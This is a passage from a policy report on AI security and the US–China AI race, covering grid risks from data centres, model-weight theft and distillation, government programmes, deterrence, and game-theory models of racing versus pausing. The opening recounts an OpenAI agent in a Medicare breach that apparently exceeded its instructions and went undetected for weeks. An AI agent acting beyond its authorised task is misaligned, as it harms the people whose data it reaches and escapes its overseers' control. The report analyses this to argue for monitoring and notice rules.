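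A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved 26 of the 92 days. Most of the delay came before discovery, when neither OpenAI nor Australian agencies had noticed what OpenAI's agent had done. Developers therefore need to monitor their agents while they are running, and governments need to detect intrusions without relying on developers to report them. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Ministers could use it to require notice and monitoring, and to name an office that must respond to reports at any hour.

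### Data centres and the grid

Data centres rely on the grid for power, and grid operators increasingly need their demand to be predictable. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, investigated and estimated the lost demand at about 1,500 megawatts.

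The cause was the failure of one lightning protection device on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, which produced six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. The data centres could tolerate each dip on its own, but some of their backup systems switched the site to its own power supply after three dips within a minute and kept it there until staff reconnected it by hand. The grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts more power than its customers were using. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down.

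This is an example of concentration risk, the danger that many things fail together because they share a weakness. If each of the 60 sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of disconnecting on a given day, the chance of all 60 disconnecting that day would be practically zero. They disconnected together because they were in the same area, were exposed to the same disturbance and had similar settings. Adding another site there would not have made the group any safer.

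Larger sites make the problem worse. The campus planned at Paducah would draw 1.8 gigawatts, so that one site, with the wrong settings, could cause a bigger disturbance than all 60 sites in Virginia did together. Sabotaging one power line could have the same effect as a failed lightning arrester.

The cheapest defence is to require data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips and to reconnect gradually if they do disconnect. This mostly involves changing settings and sometimes adding batteries, and developers should pay for it as a condition of their grid connection. Regulators can measure progress by collecting every site's settings and calculating how many megawatts of demand would disconnect if the Virginia dips happened again.

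Organisations that run essential services should come next. They need copies of their systems in another region, on a different power grid and preferably with a different cloud provider. If a hospital's main and backup systems are both in northern Virginia, they may fail at the same time.

Spare transformers are the most expensive of these protections, but buyers now wait much longer for new ones, so losing one could leave a data centre or a town without normal supply for many months. Utilities could own a shared reserve and charge all customers for it. Guards, cameras and separate control networks also matter, though no site can rule out a determined attack. Capacity in a second region protects against causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

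### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| **SL2** | A skilled individual or a small opportunistic group | $10,000 |
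| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| **SL4** | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| **SL5** | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer can do a lot at the lower levels without new technology, by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and vetting those people carefully.

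Limiting how fast data can leave the secure area is also effective, because model weight files are very large. Stealing a model with one trillion one-byte weights would take a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second it would take about 93 days, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. Text answers to customers need far less capacity, so the service can still run under such a limit.

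Stronger protection needs new hardware. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank possible measures. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while the model is running, came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof device for storing weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services, but the disclosure does not list either measure as closely aligned with those companies' business.

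Training methods are harder to protect than model weights because employees remember them. A developer can limit what each team knows and vet new staff, but researchers who cannot discuss their work with colleagues will make slower progress. Vetting by nationality would be especially harmful to a field that recruits worldwide.

The cost of stopping a capable state is therefore partly a loss of speed. A government can estimate how much of that loss to accept. If security slows a developer's work by a fraction s, the developer falls behind by 12s months each year. If the security also cuts the yearly chance of theft by d, and a theft would wipe out a lead of L months, then it protects the lead on average when:

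12s < d × L

If theft would erase a seven-month lead, and security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 25 to 5 per cent, the expected saving is 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 months a year. A 5 per cent slowdown would lose 0.6 months a year and be worth accepting, but a 15 per cent slowdown would lose 1.8 months and would not. The break-even point is just under 12 per cent. These chances of theft are invented, and the real ones are probably secret or unknown.

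If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and computing, and security against state-level attackers adds 10 per cent, that security costs $1 billion a year. The developer may refuse to pay, because it would bear the whole cost but only part of the harm from a theft. A thief could use the model against hospitals that never bought anything from the developer. Governments therefore have a reason to help by providing intelligence warnings, vetting staff and, in some cases, contributing money. In return, they should ask for something such as the right to test the developer's defences every year with a team of attackers.

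### Why distillation is harder to stop

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

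Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, and the accusations support the case for the strict export controls it favours. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the three companies learned from them. Moonshot and DeepSeek both make strong models with their own methods, and DeepSeek accounted for only a very small share of the exchanges.

Distillation is harder to detect than theft because it looks like ordinary customer use. The distillation campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. A thief has to work inside a secure system, where almost any large transfer is suspicious. Developers also cannot keep a model's answers secret, because those answers are what they sell.

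When fraudulent accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. Imagine that a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. If the developer closed every flagged account, about four in five of the customers affected would have done nothing wrong.

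No developer that sells a model's answers can prevent distillation altogether, but developers can make it slower and more expensive. Verifying the identity of heavy users is probably the most useful step, since the campaigns relied on false accounts. Developers can also watch for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, withhold the model's detailed reasoning, and warn one another about suspicious customers. Each measure burdens honest users, particularly those abroad who cannot easily prove who they are.

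Distillation weakens the case for unlimited spending on securing model weights. If a rival can reproduce most of a model's ability in six months by training on its answers, SL5 security protects a lead that is already shrinking. SL5 is still valuable because theft would give the rival the complete model immediately, and distilled models are usually weaker.

### What the government programmes do

The United States has relied mainly on cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps to distribute patches, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order also gave officials until 1 August to design a framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing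 models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model (A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rejects mandatory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter. Developers may well have concluded that cooperating was safer than refusing, which makes the framework stronger in practice than its text suggests, but also less predictable.

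Thirty days of early access would help defenders find flaws, but many operators need longer to repair them. The executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). For AI agents, the priority covers illegal access to data for a criminal purpose, so it might not cover a case like the Medicare breach, where the agent apparently exceeded its instructions.

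Britain is spending public money more directly:

| Programme | Money | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National Cyber Shield** | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million fund for British companies | Operators may not trust agents with live systems |
| **Vulnerability centre** | £70 million | AI tools that look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the economy | Finds flaws that others must repair |
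| **AI Security Institute** | £120 million extra | Testing of new models and technical standards | Measures the danger but does not repair systems |

The institute looks like good value. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. Its December result gave British organisations a date to plan around, and few private companies would publish such a finding about their own products.

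The value of the vulnerability centre is more doubtful, because finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Operators now struggle to install all these fixes. If the centre sends a small water company a list of 400 flaws, the company may be no safer. HM Treasury could address this by reserving part of the £70 million for engineers who help operators fix the flaws, and by judging the centre on how many flaws operators have fixed.

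The Shield includes plans for a regulatory sandbox where operators could try AI defence agents under supervision. This is a sensible response to the imbalance Chismon describes, but it is unlikely to protect many operators by March 2027. Ministers should therefore present it as an investment for the rest of the decade and spend separately on the NCSC's basic measures now.

### Would a deterrence policy work?

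The people whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important priority. This would be a set of clear government policies to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The argument is that a company cannot defend itself indefinitely against a hostile intelligence service, so a government has to make attacks less attractive. However, the ranking reflects informed opinion and does not show that deterrence works. Deterrence also did not rank among the six most cost-effective measures, the first of which was a shared library of security tools and guidance.

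A state that weighs costs and benefits will not attack if the chance of punishment multiplied by the cost of that punishment exceeds the value of the attack. If stolen model weights are worth $2 billion to a government that expects a 25 per cent chance of being identified and punished, the punishment would have to cost it more than $8 billion to deter the theft. Sanctions that large would also hurt the country imposing them, and the would-be thief might not believe the threat.

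An attacker's chance of being identified depends heavily on the type of attack. A developer may never learn that someone copied its weights, but a data centre outage is obvious, and investigators can examine the damage. This makes a threat to retaliate for sabotage easier to believe. If the chance of punishment in the example rose to 75 per cent, a penalty of about $2.7 billion would be enough to deter the attacker.

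The culprit may be easier to identify in cases of distillation, since Anthropic named three companies. It is harder to decide what they did wrong. They broke the terms of service by using false accounts, but any customer could buy the answers they received. If a government treated this as an attack by a foreign state, it would be threatening a serious response to something close to commercial cheating. Closing accounts, suing, and restricting a company's trade are more proportionate.

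The United States and its allies run their own intelligence operations against foreign technology, so a deterrence policy that promised to punish all AI espionage would be hard to take seriously. They could more credibly say that they will treat sabotage of data centres, or of the grid that powers them, as an attack on critical infrastructure, and respond to theft with sanctions and prosecutions. Officials could announce this within a few months and at little expense.

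Threats would not have prevented the Medicare breach, which no state ordered, and they have less effect on criminals whom a foreign government protects. Deterrence therefore deserves a few pages in a national strategy and a small share of the security budget. Repairs, backups and tighter control of model weights work even when no one can identify the attacker, so they should get most of that budget.

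## How the pursuit of a lead can become an arms race

A government that guards its data centres, buys more chips and trains its armed forces to use AI may only want to protect itself. But a rival government that sees these steps has to consider that they may be preparations for an attack. If the rival responds in kind, both countries can end up less safe.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain's navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy too, Britain's foreign secretary warned the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could threaten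 Berlin. Each government was more aware of the threat from the other's fleet than of the threat its own fleet posed.

Two conditions determine how bad the dilemma gets. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is cheaper, a country can offset a rival's build-up by spending less than the rival did, and the rival's reply will be smaller still. Suppose each side answers an increase with half as much. An extra $100 billion then leads to about $200 billion of new spending in total, including the first $100 billion, before the build-up stops. If each side has to answer with 20 per cent more, the increases get larger every round.

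The other condition is whether a country can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can't, a peaceful neighbour and an aggressive one will appear to be buying the same things. In the worst case, attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon are indistinguishable. Europe before 1914 came close to this because generals and ministers believed that attack had the advantage and acted on that belief, even though trenches and machine guns favoured the defence.

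Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or an enemy exploit them. To find out which was happening, inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets.

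The balance between attack and defence varies by field. Britain's cyber agency has warned that attackers currently have more freedom than defenders to use AI for hacking. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) expects biological weapons to favour attackers too, because making a designed virus will probably cost far less than defending against it. But in Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will still be able to destroy each other however good AI becomes. They can use decoys, disconnect their systems from networks and vary their delivery methods, and no attacker could test a disarming strike in advance. If Fearon is right, the dilemma is severe for computer networks but milder for the survival of nuclear-armed states.

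### From commercial rivalry to an arms race

OpenAI and Anthropic would compete fiercely even if China had no AI industry, because the company that releases a better model first takes customers from the others. The pursuit of a lead becomes an arms race when governments speed up AI development or military use mainly because a rival is doing so, and accept more risk as a result. A country that buys many drones because it has a use for them is not in an arms race.

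Spending alone is therefore weak evidence of an arms race, since companies that expect large profits would spend heavily anyway. Better evidence would be a government that:

- changes its plans soon after a rival's announcement, when its own needs have not changed
- shortens or waives safety tests and gives the rival as the reason
- imposes secrecy on research that scientists used to publish
- provokes the same behaviour in the rival.

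The United States shows some of these signs. Its defence strategy accepts imperfectly aligned AI for the sake of speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

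The companies also show signs of haste. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, found that outside testers in 2025 typically had a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the shift to shorter testing. Competition between American companies could explain the rest, so the shift does not show that China caused the haste.

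The evidence of a race is thinner in China. Rendall and colleagues find that the Chinese government does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Much of the talk of a race comes from the American technology industry, which has an interest in lighter regulation. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, adds that Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips. A government determined to reach superintelligence as fast as possible would probably have let them buy the chips freely.

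In 2025, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. China's military plans are mostly secret, so the lack of public statements about them proves little. On present evidence, there is a commercial race, and the American government often reasons as if there were an arms race. It is much less clear that the Chinese government is responding in the same way.

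In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that belief in a race can create one. Each country's investment looks hostile to the other, whose reaction then seems to confirm the first country's fear. What Americans say about an AI race could therefore start one.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

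Each team values its own success in building AI at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

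s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, every team chooses full safety. In both cases the teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone. Under the formula, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

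| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Its own capability** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages are useful only for comparison, because the model assumes that a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster, which nobody knows to be true.

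Surprisingly, more information can increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. When skill matters twice as much (μ = 2), two teams with full enmity face no risk if neither knows any team's capability, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each also knows the other's. Official tests that measure the gap between American and Chinese models to within a month or two could therefore encourage both sides to cut corners.

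Sarah Kreps, in the collection that bears her name, takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell what their rivals' AI can do, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. The two arguments concern different dangers, accidents and war. Good information about rivals' AI may make accidents more likely because close competitors are tempted to hurry, but it may make war less likely by preventing exaggerated fears.

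More competitors generally add danger, but there is an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the overall risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

### A game of racing or pausing

Governments can also agree to slow down, which the 2013 model leaves out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics themselves.

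In the game, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that races has a safety level of s = 0.85, so there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses has s = 1, so there is no chance of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing here means a delay for safety work, not a permanent ban, so a country that pauses can still win, but more slowly.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability:

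P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is about 2.718, Δ is the size of the lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A country that races while the other pauses gets a speed boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, which the formula adds to Δ/σ.

For two equal rivals, Δ is 0, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. With σ = 0.1, the speed boost is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, so a country that races alone wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82 per cent.

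A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. C is 0 at first, so a catastrophe is exactly as bad as losing everything to the rival.

| A country's choice and its rival's | Payoff if W = 1 | Payoff if W = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| **It races, the rival pauses** | 0.695 | 0.841 |
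| **It pauses, the rival races** | 0.182 | 0.738 |
| **Both race** | 0.425 | 0.765 |

When the winner takes everything, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.695 instead of 0.500 if the rival pauses, and 0.425 instead of 0.182 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 0.425 each, although each would have got 0.500 if both had paused.

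When the winner's advantage is small, a country does best to copy its rival. Its payoff is 0.900 for pausing and 0.841 for racing if the rival pauses, but 0.738 for pausing and 0.765 for racing if the rival races. Both countries pausing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on whether they trust each other to pause. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase rabbits if they doubt one another.

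Under the same formulas, with C still at 0, joint restraint becomes stable once W falls below about 0.39. Below about 0.10, pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races. If W stays at 1, joint restraint is stable only when C reaches about 1.59, which means a catastrophe must be more than one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good.

Uncertainty also discourages racing, because governments that doubt a sprint would succeed have less reason to risk one. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing brings less of an advantage, and the necessary value of C falls from 1.59 to 0.76.

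The problem remains even when one country has a large lead. Suppose the lead is Δ = 0.2, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1. The leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. If the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. For values of C between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race. The leader could therefore pause and still see its rival build the dangerous system.

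Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful, a view that would make restraint easier. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the creation of national AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, though President Trump has revoked that order. The game has just two players and a single round, which ends when one of them wins. Repeated rounds might let trust grow, while a third competitor would probably make restraint harder.

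### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a catastrophe makes no difference to whether countries race. In Tan's model, an AI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe it does damage D to both countries. The second country gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

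- **Deploying first:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Coming second:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). If I = 1, π = 0.85 and the loser gets nothing (S = 0), deploying first is better for any V above 1.18, however large D is.

Deployment is only worthwhile in itself if V also covers the expected damage, which means V must exceed 2.94 when D is 10 and 18.8 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.18 and that threshold the "suicide region", where a country deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the region.

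Tan's result differs from that of Roussel and colleagues' moratorium game because Tan assumes that if a country holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, so restraint protects nobody. In the moratorium game, a country that pauses lowers the risk for both, and if both pause there is no risk. Nuclear deterrence is closer to the moratorium game, because a government that doesn't launch its missiles may well prevent a war.

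Tan attributes the difference to timing, because earlier models cover the choice before a race begins, while Tan's starts with the race under way. Both results can be correct for their own stage, and if so, restraint is much easier to arrange early. In the moratorium game, a serious AI accident short of catastrophe could make governments more cautious by raising their estimate of C. Tan expects such a warning to fail, because the prize for deploying first would be as large as ever.

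The problem gets worse when a government believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 per cent. With D = 10, preventing the rival from going first is worth 10 × 0.10, or 1, which equals the cost of deployment. The government would then deploy an AI of almost any value, believing that it was protecting the world. If both governments believe their own AI is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

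In both models, a smaller prize for winning reduces the pressure to race. In Tan's example with D = 10, the suicide region disappears if the loser can expect 37.5 per cent of the value. Whether countries are bound to race therefore depends heavily on how much the winner would gain, and for how long.

### The case that winning would be decisive

The White House argues in its AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI industry will set world standards and gain wide economic and military benefits. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by American Global Strategies, an advisory firm of former senior US officials, gives more detailed reasons. It argues that nuclear weapons changed warfare, but AI can improve factories, intelligence analysis, drones and missile defence at the same time. Commanders who combine information from satellites and sensors faster than the enemy would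 have a decisive advantage. The paper also warns that if other countries build on Chinese AI, Beijing could control networks and standards they depend on.

These are good reasons to want a strong AI industry and a lead over rivals, but one victory is unlikely to make that lead permanent. American Global Strategies itself calls the contest "a marathon, not a sprint". Mahmood, who also wants American dominance, accepts that rivals can quickly catch up with the best models or steal them.

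The argument for pursuing a lead is much stronger if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow by itself. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this speedup may already have begun, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering.

The companies' figures from 2026 are mixed. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But in October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress and said about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said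 AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of code written, because experiments still need computing power and somebody has to decide which ones to run. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude led took no time, and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also helps with the rest, so the true figure could be higher. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is more striking than the level, since by the same calculation a share of 90 per cent would allow a tenfold speed-up.

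### The case that there is no finish line

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The United States won the race to the Moon when its astronauts landed there, but a country with the best AI in 2027 still has to compete in 2028. It could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Politicians who mean this by winning should say so.

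A leader that speeds up may also speed up its rivals, because knowledge spreads between them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals also learn by reading published papers, hiring each other's researchers and training their models on the outputs of other companies' models, which is known as distillation.

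Graylin makes a similar argument from history and military practice. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. US forces reportedly planned their 2026 operations against Iran with a model about 20 months old because newer ones took so long to approve, so the country with the best model does not necessarily have the best-equipped army. But Graylin probably understates America's lead over Chinese models, putting it at two to three months when broader tests suggested six to eight months for early 2026.

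Supporters of a decisive lead can fairly reply that a gap of months can mean a large gap in ability. If AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, and the follower gets the same speed-up six months later, the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace in those six months. Secrecy could also slow the leaks. DeepSeek learned from o1 because OpenAI sold it to the public, and a company that kept its best model for internal research would reveal less.

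Arbel and Tokson answer that research usually makes each improvement harder to find than the last. They expect chips, factories and electricity to become the real limits, and the follower to catch up once its own AI starts to improve itself. But they concede that leads in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. If hardware does become the limit on AI, the country with most of the world's AI chips could keep its lead longer than they expect. China's strength in building power stations would help it on electricity but not on chips.

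Their best remaining point is that a technical lead does not give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival, and trying to use it that way would be very dangerous. A rival has more reason to use force to prevent a lead the more decisive it appears. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that governments act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack first even if they were wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over research that looks harmless, but think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

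Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would allow the United States to slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. That would be a benefit, but it requires a government willing to give up part of its lead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current administration would do so, and point out that the plan also depends on China waiting while the United States finishes the safety work.

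The winner's advantage, W, is therefore probably small in selling models, where customers switch easily, and larger but brief in hacking. It could be very large in economic growth if AI research keeps accelerating. Lasting military control over another nuclear power looks unlikely on this evidence. No government can reliably estimate W, so each will act on its own beliefs about how large W is.

In the moratorium game, a mistaken belief on one side is enough to start a race. Suppose American leaders think that the winner takes everything (W = 1), while Chinese leaders think the advantage is small (W = 0.2), and C is 0 for both. The United States will race whatever China does. China would prefer that both countries pause, which is worth 0.900 to it, but if the United States races, China gets 0.765 by racing and 0.738 by pausing, so it races too.

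## Keeping a lead while limiting the race

A mistaken belief can start a race, so a government that wants to stay ahead has to consider what its rival believes. It can reassure a rival in six main ways, from changing the wording of a speech to letting foreign inspectors into data centres. The more demanding measures remove more of the danger, but a country also gains more by cheating on them, so they require better ways to detect cheating.

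| Measure | Cost to the leader | What a rival could gain by cheating | How others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrained language** | Almost nothing | A little time while others relax | Budgets that do not match the speeches |
| **Incident channel** | Embarrassment and a few secrets | A false excuse for a real attack | Records on the victim's network |
| **Shared safety testing** | Some knowledge of test methods | Approval for a dangerous model | The released model behaves differently |
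| **Rules on military use** | Speed in a few missions | Faster attacks | Hardly at all in peacetime |
| **Agreed pacing** | Months of lead and some sales | A lead hidden inside a laboratory | Resident evaluators and whistleblowers |
| **Verified limits** | The same, plus access for inspectors | A larger hidden lead | Chip records, power use, inspections |

### Official language and incident channels

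Ministers can soften their language immediately without giving up any chips or research. They could stop describing AI leadership as a contest that one country will win, and present it as a way to raise incomes and protect hospitals. A rival that talked peacefully while building weapons would gain little, because softer speeches do not stop other countries from preparing.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump made the US government's language more alarming by ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the new term covers AI in general. Researchers normally use it for AI far beyond human ability, so a Chinese analyst who reads about an American "super intelligence" programme may not know whether it involves a superhuman system or a chatbot.

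The two governments have made more progress on communication. After Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) contain nearly identical passages on AI, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

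| Subject | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue on risks and benefits** | Established | Established |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel for incidents** | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Name of the technology** | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders accepted | "AI" throughout |

Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

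It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI during trade consultations before the summit. That may be why both statements refer to the "next" exchange. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been launched. He could have meant that delegates had met or only that the dialogue had been announced. Neither government appears to have published a list of participants or any results.

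China and the United States also seem to want different things from their AI dialogue. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

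The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves little. News of the Medicare breach by OpenAI's agent took about three months to reach Australia's prime minister. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese military network by accident, Chinese commanders might take it for an attack, and a message within hours could prevent a crisis. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments have not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. This definition is too vague for an official who has to decide quickly whether to call.

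The main drawback is that a government has to admit its failures, which may reveal weaknesses. A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. Requiring technical records within a few days would make that harder, because the victim could compare them with its own. No agreement can force the other side to answer, though. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call. Regular test calls would at least show that the line was staffed.

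### Shared testing and rules on military use

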